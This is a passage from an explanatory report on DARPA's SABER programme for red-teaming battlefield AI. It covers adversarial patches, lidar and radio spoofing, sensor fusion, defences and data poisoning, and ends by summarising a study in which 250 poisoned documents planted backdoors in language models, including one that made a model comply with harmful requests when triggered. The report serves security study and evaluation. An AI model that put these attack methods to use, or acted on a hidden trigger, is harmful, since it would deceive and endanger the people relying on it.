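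One bidder asked whether the blue team would definitely retrain its model on data that the red team had poisoned. DARPA gave no guarantee, but said it would test poisoned data pipelines. Without a guarantee, an attack could fail either because the poison did not work or because it never reached the training program. The organisers would have to track the poisoned files to tell which had happened. The distinction matters because the first outcome depends on the model and the second on how the owner handles data.

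### A ground vehicle, then drones

The programme has two nine-month exercises, each with four experiments, in months 1, 3, 6 and 9. Each experiment takes about a week. In month 1 the team uses only existing tools, to establish a baseline, and in the later experiments it adds what the contractors have built. The gaps of two or three months give the contractors time to find out why something failed and fix it.

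In the first exercise, an autonomous ground vehicle drives across rough terrain to a goal, and the red team tries to reduce its average speed. The attack affects speed indirectly, through the vehicle's software. Perception software locates the vehicle, classifies its surroundings and builds a three-dimensional map. Planning software uses the map to judge which ground the vehicle can cross and how certain that judgement is, then sets a route and controls the wheels. If the perception software mistakes tall grass for a boulder, the planning software may slow the vehicle or send it on a detour, even though the planning software is working as designed.

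The vehicle will probably carry colour and thermal cameras, satellite positioning, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. DARPA told bidders to consider effects on several sensors, because the vehicle might not react to a boulder that appears in the camera image but not in the lidar measurements. One bidder's question called the vehicle RACER, the name of a DARPA programme for fast off-road driving, and DARPA answered without correcting the name. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes a demonstration at Fort Knox in which four RACER vehicles searched the countryside for simulated enemies. They moved and detected targets on their own, but a person had to approve any shot. SABER would have to test how well such vehicles navigate and detect targets when an adversary attacks their perception.

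The second exercise uses drones with rotors, on missions such as reconnaissance and strike, and the red team tries to make the missions fail. The blue team is hardening these drones against electronic warfare by adding AI that can complete a mission when jamming has cut off the human pilot. Bastian's slide shows how an attacker could exploit this defence by jamming the drone so that it switches to AI control, then manipulating the data the AI depends on.

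Bastian chose the two systems because they differ in ways that affect an attack:

| | Ground vehicle | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Daylight and its own lamps | Ambient light only |
| Movement | Two dimensions, constrained | Three dimensions, unconstrained |
| Where the team can reach it | Along predictable paths | Anywhere, since the drone can approach from any direction |
| Sensors | Several kinds, including lidar and radar | Colour camera, possibly a thermal camera |
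| Aim of the attack | Lower average speed | More failed missions |

The ground vehicle is easier to ambush because the red team can guess its route and prepare a few places along it. It has more sensors to deceive than the drone, but a pattern used against the drone has to work from above, at unknown angles and distances. Bastian expected kill chains developed on two different systems to carry over to new ones. This is plausible for the general approach, but two systems are a small sample, and a specific attack may depend heavily on the model.

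### How SABER scores an attack

To compare attacks that work in different ways, DARPA combines damage, time and cost in one score, the AI Red Team Effectiveness metric:

ARTE = 1 / (θP·P + θT·T + θC·C)

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. If a vehicle averages 10 metres per second normally and 8 under attack, *P* is 0.8. *T* is the time the team needs to generate and deliver the attack, and *C* is the cost, both scaled between zero and one after the baseline experiment. The weights *θ* express how much each quantity matters in the setting and add up to one. Low values of *P*, *T* and *C* make the sum small and the score high, so attacks score high when they do a lot of damage quickly and at low cost.

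The target is to raise the score above the baseline by 10% by month 3, 20% by month 6 and 40% by month 9. Because the sum is in the denominator, a 40% higher score requires the sum to fall by about 29%.

The following figures are invented. The scores in the fourth column give performance, time and cost a weight of 1/3 each, and those in the last column give performance a weight of 0.6 and time and cost 0.2 each. The percentages compare each score with the baseline in the same column.

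| Result | *P* | *T*, *C* | ARTE, equal weights | ARTE, performance weighted more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.8 | 0.6, 0.4 | 1.67 | 1.47 |
| More damage, somewhat quicker and cheaper | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.3 | 2.31 (+38%) | 2.17 (+48%) |
| Same damage, much quicker and cheaper | 0.8 | 0.3, 0.18 | 2.34 (+41%) | 1.74 (+18%) |
| No attack at all | 1.0 | 0, 0 | 3.00 (+80%) | 1.67 (+13%) |

With equal weights, the team that cuts the vehicle to half its normal speed just misses the 40% target, while the team that does no more damage than before but works faster and spends less meets it. When performance is weighted more heavily, the first team scores higher. Readers therefore need to know the weights and the three quantities to tell whether a rise in ARTE means that attacks have become more harmful. Bastian noted that the weights may change between the two exercises, in which case the scores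 for the vehicle and the drones will not be comparable.

In the last row, an attack that never takes place outscores all the others under equal weights because it costs nothing and takes no time. No evaluator would accept this result, but the formula does not exclude it, and it also favours almost harmless attacks that cost almost nothing. Bastian's slides include a sketch of a "feasibility boundary" around acceptable combinations of damage, time and cost, which could solve the problem if it set a minimum level of damage.

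His slides and the announcement also differ on how to calculate *P* for the drones. The slides list the mission failure rate as the red team's measure and divide it by the normal success rate. With that ratio, *P* would rise as more missions failed, so a more effective attack would get a worse score. With the announcement's definition, *P* falls as more missions fail. If drones complete 90% of missions normally and 45% under attack, *P* is 0.5.

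Counting an attack's time and cost is still useful. A cheap attack that slows every vehicle by a fifth may trouble an army more than an expensive one that stops a single vehicle. Counting time and cost also discourages the red team from demonstrating an attack that no opponent could afford. But a state at war may care little about expense. If months of calculation lower a red team's score, the score will understate the threat from an opponent able and willing to take that long.

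ARTE does not measure whether anyone would notice the attack. DARPA said it would experiment with stealth, which may matter more than speed for data poisoning, because a poisoned model does harm only for as long as its owner trusts it. A vehicle's average speed can also mislead, because hesitating in front of tall grass lowers it, while driving quickly in the wrong direction does not, even though that is the more serious failure.

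The score must also provide evidence for the hypothesis behind the programme, that a red team with SABER's tools assesses a system better than a team without them. DARPA compares the same team's scores in month 1 and in later months. By month 9 that team will have attacked the same kind of system three times and will know it much better, so its score could rise even if the new tools were useless. A second team that practised for just as long with the old tools would show whether practice or the new tools caused the rise, but the published design doesn't include one. DARPA also told bidders to expect little or no capability at the first experiment, and a weak baseline makes a 40% rise easier to achieve.

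For these reasons the separate values of *P*, *T* and *C* will be more informative than the combined score. The announcement supports this, since it describes the metric as a way to find a range of viable attacks instead of a single best one. With the separate values, a commander could see that one attack stops a vehicle after a month of preparation and another slows it slightly within an hour, and decide which to guard against.

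### Contracts and schedule

DARPA had told bidders to plan for a start in early November 2025, but the known contracts began three months later. HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026), a contract record, lists an award to Lockheed Martin worth up to $4,699,075, running from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028. HigherGov's *HR001126CE030* (2026) lists an award to BAE Systems worth up to $3,888,370 for the same period. Both records list 51 bids, which suggests considerable interest in a field where Bastian had found hardly any established capability.

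In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract. It leads work on physical attacks, with a partner that specialises in autonomous systems, and will take part in field tests. The three awards total about $12.6 million, and there may be others. This is a modest sum for a programme that has to build tools in four technical fields and take them to eight field experiments, although other budgets or awards would pay for the blue teams' vehicles and the government team.

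*BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) describes techniques for assessing vulnerabilities, which means attacking the systems. The headline is misleading because it suggests that BAE Systems will build protections.

The announcement reserves the first four months for preparation. If February 2026 counts as month 1, the ground-vehicle exercise runs from June 2026 to February 2027, with experiments in June, August and November 2026 and in February 2027. The drone exercise follows from March to November 2027. The last two months of the contracts are for final reports and handing over the tools. On this schedule, two experiments with the ground vehicle should have taken place by October 2026. There appear to be no public results from either, so SABER cannot yet show how far battlefield attacks fall short of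 laboratory ones. An account of the whole ground-vehicle exercise would probably not appear until after it ends in February 2027.

### What SABER leaves out

In reply to a bidder's question, DARPA said that SABER covers only discriminative models, not large language models or similar systems. Its results will therefore not apply directly to a model such as Claude in Project Maven, where an opponent might hide misleading text among the documents that the model reads. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian defended the choice by saying that industry was already red-teaming generative models but was not concentrating on classic machine learning built into battlefield systems. DARPA also wrote in the announcement that discriminative models will be widespread in military systems in the near term.

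DARPA also put defence out of scope, telling bidders that SABER would assess vulnerabilities and was "not interested in defense". The red team will share feedback with the blue teams, but improving their systems is not one of its tasks, and repairs do not count towards the score. Someone else has to develop a countermeasure and pay for another test to see whether it works. The programme could leave the Pentagon with a well-documented list of attacks and systems that are still vulnerable to them.

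The tools could also be used offensively. When a bidder asked about attacking an adversary's AI-enabled drones, DARPA answered that this was certainly within scope. A technique that exposes a weakness in an American drone may also work on a Russian or Chinese one, and publishing it would warn the adversary. This gives the Pentagon another reason for secrecy, and possibly a reason not to share a remedy widely.

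Contractors need DARPA's approval to publish anything about the programme, and everyone who takes part in the exercises needs a security clearance of Secret or higher. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a detailed report on how to slow a vehicle would help anyone fighting it. But secrecy may also prevent outside researchers from checking the baseline, the weights or the number of failed attempts. DARPA could reduce this problem by releasing the range of *P* at each level of access without describing the attacks. Researchers could then tell whether their laboratory figures are roughly right for the battlefield or far too high.

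## Attacks through sensors, signals and physical objects

Every sensor takes in light, radio waves or laser pulses from outside, and SABER's physical and electronic-warfare vectors both exploit this. An opponent can interfere with the input *x* in three ways.

| | What the opponent does | What the sensor delivers | Example for the drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Drowns out the signal | Nothing useful | The drone loses satellite positioning |
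| Spoofing | Imitates a real signal | A false measurement | Counterfeit satellite signals shift the drone's position |
| Adversarial disturbance | Adds a change calculated to mislead the model | An accurate record of an altered scene or signal | The camera records a patterned roof correctly, but the model finds no truck |

Jamming is usually the easiest attack to notice because data stops arriving, whereas during spoofing it keeps arriving. A lidar measures distance by timing the return of its laser pulses, so a delayed copy of a pulse makes an object seem further away. The survey *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes an experiment in which a delayed echo from a wall made a lidar report the wrong distance. In another experiment, injected signals made a lidar ignore real echoes, so the same kind of equipment can also hide objects.

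The sensor still works correctly during an adversarial disturbance, so a better camera or a jam-resistant antenna may not help, and a technician who checks the equipment will find no fault.

These attacks need both electronic-warfare and machine-learning skills. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes tests that replayed a known spoofing attack against Apollo, the self-driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. The lidar recorded the false points, but none of these blind attempts produced a false obstacle in the software. A real car about 7 metres ahead returned many more points, over a much wider angle, than the spoofing equipment could inject. Working alone, a signals specialist might have reported success because the lidar recorded the false points, and a machine-learning specialist might have designed a phantom car that no available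 transmitter could create.

### How a small change raises the model's error

An evasion attack turns the search that training performs around. With the weights *θ* fixed, the attacker looks for a change *δ* to the input that makes the model's loss *L*, a measure of its error, as large as possible:

maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), subject to ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

Here ‖*δ*‖ is the size of the change and *ε* is the largest size the attacker will accept. For a digital picture, this limit can keep the change invisible to people. For a radio signal, it caps the power of the disturbance, according to *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification* (2025).

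Small changes to many pixels can add up to a large effect. Suppose a model adds up 10,000 pixel values, each multiplied by either +0.01 or −0.01, and marks a truck if the sum is above 1. An attacker who changes every pixel by 0.02 in the most harmful direction moves the sum by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02, or 2. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the sum by about 0.02. Real models are more complicated, but they too can withstand random noise and still fail against a calculated disturbance of the same strength.

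*Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025), a paper on radio signals, lists several versions of this search. One finds the smallest *δ* that causes a mistake. Another finds a universal *δ* that works on any signal of a certain kind, which is useful outside a laboratory, where an opponent rarely knows the exact input in advance.

### Why a printed pattern has to work on average

Someone who paints a truck's roof has to choose the pattern before the drone arrives. The pattern can be as conspicuous as the opponent likes, but it covers only part of the picture, and nobody knows from what height or angle the camera will record it. The attacker therefore maximises the average loss over many possible views:

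maximise E<sub>*t*</sub>[*L*(*f*(*t*(*x*, *δ*)), *y*)]

In this formula, *t* is one combination of distance, angle, light and weather, and E is the average over all such combinations. Researchers call the method expectation over transformation.

*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) measured how much less effective a decal is when one pattern must work for all vehicles and views. The researchers used computer-generated aerial images and a model that marks which pixels belong to vehicles. On 24 images, patterns calculated separately for each image succeeded every time, even when limited to printable colours. A single printable pattern for all vehicles and views succeeded on 42% of the same images. The individual patterns also made the model miss 26% of the vehicle pixels outside the decal, compared with 3% for the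 single pattern, which did little more than hide the part of the vehicle it covered.

Distance removes fine detail as well. At a typical height in the simulation, each pixel covered 5.6 centimetres of ground, so a decal 2 metres wide was about 36 pixels across. In views from almost directly above, the general pattern's success rate fell from 69% at 19–30 metres to 4% at 50–63 metres. Across all heights, it fell from 29% within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. The time of day mattered less, with success rates between 11% and 17%. A red team that tests a pattern from only one height could therefore report a misleadingly high or low success rate.

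*AdvDyn* (2026) notes that patterns that exploit colour have no effect on a thermal camera, which measures emitted heat. This should help the example drone, which carries both a colour camera and a thermal one. However, *CDUPatch* (2025) describes a car-roof patch that targets both types, designed by predicting how each colour pattern would appear in infrared. In outdoor photographs, detectors for both types missed the car from several angles, although the effect varied with conditions. A second camera is therefore a weaker safeguard if one object can mislead both.

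### From digital images to real cars

*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2021) reports the most useful field test of such patterns. The researchers attacked a car detector to which they had full access. They put one printed pattern on the roofs of cars and arranged another in strips on the ground around them. They filmed three cars on a side street and in a car park, collecting about 7,350 frames with and without patterns. The table shows how far the patterns lowered the detector's objectness score, its confidence that an object is present.

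| Pattern and place | Calculated pattern, inserted digitally | Random pattern, inserted digitally | Calculated pattern, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof, side street | 71% | 29% | 66–80% |
| Ground strips, side street | 81% | 22% | 25–57% |
| Roof, car park | 88% | 51% | 25–79% |

The ground strips worked best on screen and lost much of their effect in print. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) suggests that the strips depend on their exact position relative to the car, whereas a roof pattern moves with it. On the side street, the roof pattern worked about as well in print as on screen. Results in the car park ranged from a 79% reduction for a blue car in the shade to 25% for a white car in the sun. The test cannot show whether the paint or the light caused this difference.

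These percentages are reductions in confidence, which do not always lead to a miss. If the detector reports anything above 0.5, it still reports a car whose score falls from 0.9 to 0.6. Du and colleagues did not print a random pattern for comparison. Since random patterns had a considerable effect in digital tests, part of the printed patterns' effect probably came from covering the car, whatever the pattern.

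Woo and Lee repeat the physical results of the earlier field test, with the same frame counts and values, and credit Du and colleagues in their table. The digital results are new. A calculated roof pattern reduced mean average precision, a common detection score, from 56% to 6%. Woo and Lee attribute the losses mainly to the calculated patterns, but in this case a random pattern alone reduced the score to 20%, which accounts for 36 of the 50 points lost.

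Shrestha and colleagues compared every pattern with a control decal of the same size. Against four object detectors, the calculated patterns succeeded in 3–7% of simulated cases and the controls in 1–5%. Putting any object of that size on the vehicle accounted for between half and nine tenths of the patterns' apparent success. A red team that leaves out this comparison could report a weakness to calculated patterns when a plain tarpaulin would work nearly as well.

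Shrestha and colleagues also printed a decal and photographed it on two die-cast model cars. Of the 24 pairs of photographs, 21 fell within the simulated range of heights, and the attack failed in all 21. If its true success rate were 13.3%, 21 failures in a row would happen 5% of the time. The simulated rate was 12.1%, so the test was too small to show whether printing weakened the attack. They warn against applying their limit to full-size vehicles outdoors.

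They cite two other studies that found a gap between digital and physical success, but the physical data in one, by Woo and Lee, is not new. In the other, Hartnett and colleagues tested printed patterns against overhead detectors and concluded that the threat may be lower than earlier work suggested. Attacks probably do succeed less often in the field than in the laboratory, but these tests don't support a fixed reduction that a red team could apply to laboratory figures. In the side-street test, the drop was close to zero.

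### Disturbing a radio-signal classifier

Signals intelligence analysts use models to identify modulation, the way a transmitter encodes data in a radio wave. This helps them monitor who is using the spectrum. A sender can add a disturbance *δ* to the transmission to mislead an eavesdropper's classifier.

The sender's own side must still be able to read the message. *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* (Flowers, Buehrer and Headley, 2019) therefore judges such attacks mainly by the bit error rate, the share of transmitted bits that arrive wrong. A stronger disturbance may fool the classifier more often, but it also garbles more of the message. It hardly matters here whether people can perceive the change, which is a common concern in image attacks.

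Flowers and colleagues distinguish between attackers who alter the classifier's input directly, those who add the disturbance in the transmitter and those who send it from a separate device. A separate device has the additional problem that its disturbance is not synchronised with the signal. They found that effects in the receiver can considerably weaken an attack sent over the air. The equation for *δ* doesn't show whether an opponent has the necessary power and timing, but the electronic-warfare specialist on a red team can work this out.

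Unlike the printed patterns, disturbances added to signals remained effective in a test with real transmissions. *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes how researchers sent ordinary and disturbed signals to a classifier over distances of 4 to 16 feet (1.2 to 4.9 metres). At the shortest distance, accuracy was 5.4% lower than in simulation for ordinary signals and 3.7% lower for disturbed ones. From there to the longest distance, it fell by less than 1% for both, although the signal lost more than nine tenths of its power. In another part of the experiment, the researchers added ordinary noise as a control, and it did not lower accuracy substantially.

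One possible reason is that a transmitter can reproduce a calculated signal more exactly than a printer and a distant camera can reproduce a pattern. But the experiment's range of 5 metres is very short for signals intelligence. A receiver several kilometres away would pick up a weaker signal, along with reflections and other transmissions. The experiment shows that a disturbance can survive transmission, but not how far away it would still work.

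### When sensors disagree

Vehicles often combine several sensors so that one can expose an error in another. In a 2025 essay in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, Shaza Arif recommends using independent types of sensor so that an attack on one does not disable the whole system. How much this helps depends on how the software combines the measurements. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a survey, traces how hiding an object's lidar echo can lead to a collision. For this to happen, the software must give the lidar more weight than the other sensors, the disturbance must continue and the object must be close. Otherwise, the vehicle may still react to the object.

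In early fusion, software combines the sensors' raw data before the model interprets it. In late fusion, software interprets each sensor's data separately and then compares the results. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (2026), another survey, concludes that current methods of both kinds are poorly equipped to withstand attacks. False raw data can mislead early fusion, while late fusion can fail when the results contradict each other.

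Contradictions between sensors are hard to interpret because they also occur without an attack. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) exploited this by using mirrors to create plausible lidar detections with nothing matching in the camera image. The result looked like an ordinary sensor disagreement, although the real-world tests were limited to low speed and clear, dry weather. Software that brakes at every disagreement will often stop for nothing, but ignoring disagreements may lead it to hit a real obstacle.

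An opponent could also try to make the false measurements agree. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) describes an attack that gives the camera and the lidar matching evidence of an object that doesn't exist. The researchers inserted both sets of false data directly into a computer simulation. They showed that the software that combines data from the two sensors could accept the false object, but not that anyone could deliver both signals to a moving vehicle at the right moment.

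A more promising check compares what an object looks like with how it moves. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) studied explosive drone boats that approach a port disguised as fishing or pleasure craft. It first tested whether calculated patterns on the hulls could fool camera models. The patterns hid the boat in up to 29% of attempts, and less often when the attacker knew less about the model. None of the 420 configurations made the model label a hostile boat as harmless. Hiding from the camera helps the attacker little if radar still tracks the boat, because the defender can raise an alarm whenever a radar track has no matching camera detection.

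A physical disguise gets past that alarm because the camera detects the boat but labels it harmless. Reifschneider therefore compared the label with the boat's speed and how quickly it was closing on the port. To test this, he took real tracks of harmless vessels and replaced the last part with a simulated attack. The closing-speed check flagged 94–95% of boats labelled as recreational that headed straight for the target at 15–20 knots from within 4 nautical miles. A check of speed alone flagged 12%.

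The two checks together gave false alarms on 4.9% of all harmless traffic and 12.3% of recreational traffic. If 200 pleasure boats approached a port in a day, about 25 would trigger false alarms. An attacker could stay below both limits, but the closing-speed limit would then force the boat to take at least 31 minutes to cover 6 nautical miles. A boat that turns towards its target late can leave the defender only about a minute to respond after the alarm.

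Reifschneider's figures come entirely from digital tests, with recorded ship-transponder positions in place of radar tracks. He also assumes that the attacker cannot falsify the radar measurement. This is reasonable if the attacker is a militia with converted fishing boats, but less safe if it is a state, since *The Next Frontier in AV Security* describes spoofing that creates phantom objects on a radar or suppresses real ones. An electronic-warfare specialist should test that assumption before a port relies on the check.

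### Training the model and checking its input

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct answers for the altered inputs. The program then searches for weights that perform well even under the worst change it can find:

minimise over *θ* the sum over *D* of max<sub>‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*</sub> *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*)

Adversarial training is slower than ordinary training because each step includes a small attack. It also often reduces accuracy somewhat on unaltered inputs. It protects best against the kinds of change the developer included, so a model hardened against faint noise may still fail when a roof has a bold pattern on it.

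Another defence checks the input before the model uses it. For example, software can blur or replace suspicious regions of an image. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compares 11 defences against patches, using 13 attacks and 11 detectors. Training the defences on a wider range of patches improved average precision by 15.09%. Attackers who adapted to a defence could still largely bypass it, although complex defences and those with a random element were harder to bypass.

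How accurately a defence located the patch did not reliably predict whether it protected the object. A filter might find the pattern on a truck's roof and erase it so thoroughly that the detector no longer recognises the truck. A red team should therefore check whether the system detects the truck after filtering. Shrestha and colleagues add that defence tests need a control decal, because without one testers may credit the filter with removing an effect that any object of that size would have.

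A system can also reject an input instead of classifying it. The neural rejection system for radio signals passes features from the classifier's last layer to a second classifier, whose scores help decide whether to accept the input. This can prevent a confident wrong answer, but an opponent who causes enough rejections has in effect jammed the classifier. Passing doubtful cases to a person has a similar drawback because, as Arif points out, it takes away some of the speed for which armed forces adopted AI.

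### What GARD left behind

Years before SABER, DARPA started a large programme on such defences called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). DARPA (2019) criticised existing defences for protecting only against specific, predefined attacks. GARD was meant to produce defences that worked against a wider range of attacks.

The programme built Armory, a testbed where researchers can repeat known attacks against a defence and change the scenario. Armory uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that others had started and GARD developed further (DARPA, 2021). The programme also used APRICOT, a public collection of images of physical patches. According to ExecutiveGov (2021), the programme's manager wanted researchers to understand how their ideas really worked and to avoid common mistakes that weaken a defence.

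Pentagon budget documents show that GARD was due to wind down in fiscal 2024 and hand its results to other offices. DARPA's Matt Turek told DefenseScoop (2024) that the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against physical attacks and added noise, and that the Chief Digital and AI Office had received some of the tools. He gave no figures, and DARPA's public accounts of the programme contain no measured gain in accuracy under attack. There is therefore better reason to trust GARD's testing tools than its defences. The 2025 comparison also suggests that the problem GARD was meant to solve remains open, since attackers who adapted to published defences could still bypass them.

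### When ordinary camouflage fools the detector

Suppose an army hangs new netting over its vehicles to hide them from people, and the netting also happens to fool a drone's model. As with an adversarial disturbance, the camera takes an accurate picture and the model misreads it. But nobody calculated *δ* or considered the model when choosing the netting.

In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage and tested it on real photographs of camouflaged ones. Performance dropped substantially, even though the vehicles were mostly close and clearly visible. The main difficulty was telling similar types apart when branches or netting covered their distinguishing parts.

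The researchers then used image-generating models to add artificial camouflage to the training pictures. This raised mean average precision by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 points for netting. For multispectral camouflage, which also works outside visible light, it rose by 4.4 points, and only after the team had adapted the image generator with 14 pairs of pictures. Developers can thus partly fix this weakness before they have many photographs of the new camouflage.

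DARPA distinguishes natural changes in data from deliberate manipulation of a model. Under this distinction, the netting starts out as a natural change, even though an enemy put it there. It becomes an evasion attack if the enemy notices that vehicles under one kind of net survive more often and issues that net to every unit. The enemy is then searching for *δ* by trial and error. It can do this without weights or equations, and it may know no more about the model than an attacker with hidden-box access.

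An analyst may not be able to tell from the pattern which case applies. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) offers red teams calculated patterns that use a fixed set of colours and resemble existing camouflage designs. The analyst could compare a captured net with an ordinary one of the same size and similar colours. If the captured net causes many more misses, it exploits something specific to the model, though this could still be chance. If both cause the same number, the developer should first add pictures of netted vehicles to the training data.

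## How data poisoning compromises training

Adding pictures of netted vehicles to the training set *D* improves a detector only if the pictures and their labels are genuine. Because training minimises the average error on *D*, a false label counts as much as a true one. An opponent who gets examples into *D* therefore changes the error that training minimises, so the training program can work as designed and still produce a harmful model.

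### Ten false samples

A simple detector shows how this happens. Suppose it must separate decoys from real vehicles using one sensor reading per object. The developer collects readings from 100 decoys, which average 2, and 100 vehicles, which average 8. Training sets a threshold at 5, halfway between the two averages, and the detector reports any object with a higher reading as a vehicle.

An opponent adds ten decoy samples with a reading of 20. The average of the 110 samples labelled "decoy" rises to (100 × 2 + 10 × 20) / 110, or about 3.6, and the threshold moves to about 5.8. The detector now misses every vehicle with a reading between 5 and 5.8, even though the opponent has not touched the vehicle samples, the program or the sensor.

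The attack barely changes overall accuracy. If genuine readings scatter around their averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the developer tests on equal numbers of decoys and vehicles, the detector misses about 0.13% of vehicles before the attack and gets 99.9% of all objects right. Afterwards, it misses about 1.5% of vehicles, roughly eleven times as many, but still gets 99.3% of all objects right.

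The attack's effect depends on the opponent's share of the data. If the developer later adds 900 genuine decoys, the threshold falls back to about 5.1, even if the ten false samples remain. The false samples are easy to find because no genuine object has a reading of 20. But when each example is a photograph with a million pixels, a false one can be unusual in ways that nobody would think to look for.

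### Degradation, targeted errors and backdoors

Attackers can poison data for different ends. General degradation makes the model perform worse on most inputs, so that its owner stops trusting it or has to collect the data again. A targeted error affects only inputs the attacker chooses, such as images of one type of air-defence vehicle, and doesn't require any special marking on them. A backdoor affects only inputs that contain such a marking, called the trigger.

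| Aim | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| General degradation | Falls noticeably, since this is the aim | Of little use, because the attacker wants no particular output |
| Targeted error | Falls slightly | Share of the chosen vehicles that the model gets wrong |
| Backdoor | Stays almost the same | Share of inputs with the trigger that produce the attacker's output |

A developer is likely to notice a general drop in performance before other effects of poisoning. ExecutiveGov cites a finding that poisoning 3% of training data caused an 11% drop in accuracy, but applying this figure to a vehicle detector would require knowing the model, the task and the type of poison. Targeted errors are harder to see. If air-defence vehicles make up 1% of the test images, a model that misses all of them loses only one percentage point of accuracy. Separate results for each vehicle type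 would expose this problem but not a backdoor, because ordinary test images do not contain the trigger.

One more measurement in the simple detector shows why a backdoor does so little damage to clean accuracy. Let *r* be the reading, and let *t* be 1 if an object carries a certain painted mark and 0 if it does not. The detector computes a score

*s* = *ar* + *b* + *wt*

and reports a vehicle if *s* is above zero. Training sets *a*, *b* and *w*. No genuine sample carries the mark, so *wt* is zero for all of them, and *w* has no effect on the detector's error. If an opponent adds ten marked vehicles with the label "decoy", the program can reduce its error on them by making *w* strongly negative, and nothing in the genuine data pulls *w* back. From then on the detector takes marked vehicles for decoys, while unmarked objects get almost the same score as before.

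Another 900 genuine decoys would not help in this case, because none of them has the mark. The number of poisoned samples can therefore matter more than their share of the data. In a real network, however, each weight contributes to many features, and further training on clean data may gradually weaken a backdoor.

### False labels and correct ones

In label flipping, the attacker changes an image's label *y*, for instance from "tank" to "tractor", but leaves the image itself unchanged. Random flips degrade the model in general, flips confined to one type of vehicle cause a targeted error, and flips confined to marked vehicles create a backdoor. Clean accuracy falls as the attacker flips more labels on ordinary images, but it can stay high if only marked images have false labels. A few samples can produce a high attack success rate because each false label contradicts its image, creating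 a large error for training to reduce. Anyone who compares the image with its label can also notice this contradiction and detect the attack.

In clean-label poisoning, the attacker leaves every label correct but alters the images or influences which ones enter the training set. Suppose an opponent paints the same mark on dozens of tractors near the front. A drone films them, and the unit's own staff correctly label them "tractor". If the model associates the mark with tractors, it may later classify a marked tank as a tractor. Checking the labels against the images would not reveal this attack, and the model's accuracy on unmarked images would barely change.

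However, the attack success rate will usually be lower than with the same number of flipped labels. The shape of a tractor already leads the model to the right answer, so its error on these images is small and using the mark barely reduces it. An attacker could alter the images to make the shape less useful, but that takes more control over the images than painting the mark provides.

### The study of 250 documents

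Researchers studying data poisoning in language models used to assume that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so under this assumption the attacker needs more poisoned documents as models grow. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the share or the number of poisoned documents. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic.

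The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per weight (a token is a word or part of one), which makes good use of a given computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each data set at random positions. They ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

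Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish. The researchers wanted a model that writes normally until the trigger appears and then produces gibberish. They had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger and compared the continuations' perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was noticeably broken.

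The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the largest one. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, but the extra text did not protect it.

Souly and colleagues then continued training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights, adding poisoned samples that taught it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples the model was trained on. When they packed many poisoned samples into the same training step, the attack needed more samples in total. They suspect this is because the model needs a certain number of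 separate steps with poisoned samples to learn the behaviour. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

The pattern also held for fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The researchers fine-tuned a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how often the attack succeeded. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and it usually refused when the researchers used a similar-looking phrase instead. It also scored about as well on standard language tests as a model fine-tuned without poisoned examples.

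The 250 documents made the models produce gibberish, which a user would notice at once. The experiment leaves open whether so few documents could make a model give a plausible false answer or carry out a harmful action. Souly and colleagues did not give the pretrained models the safety training that commercial developers add later, nor did they try to get documents into a developer's real data. Their largest model had 13 billion weights, so ExecutiveGov overstates the result when it reports that 250 documents can create a backdoor in a language model "of any size".

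### Later experiments

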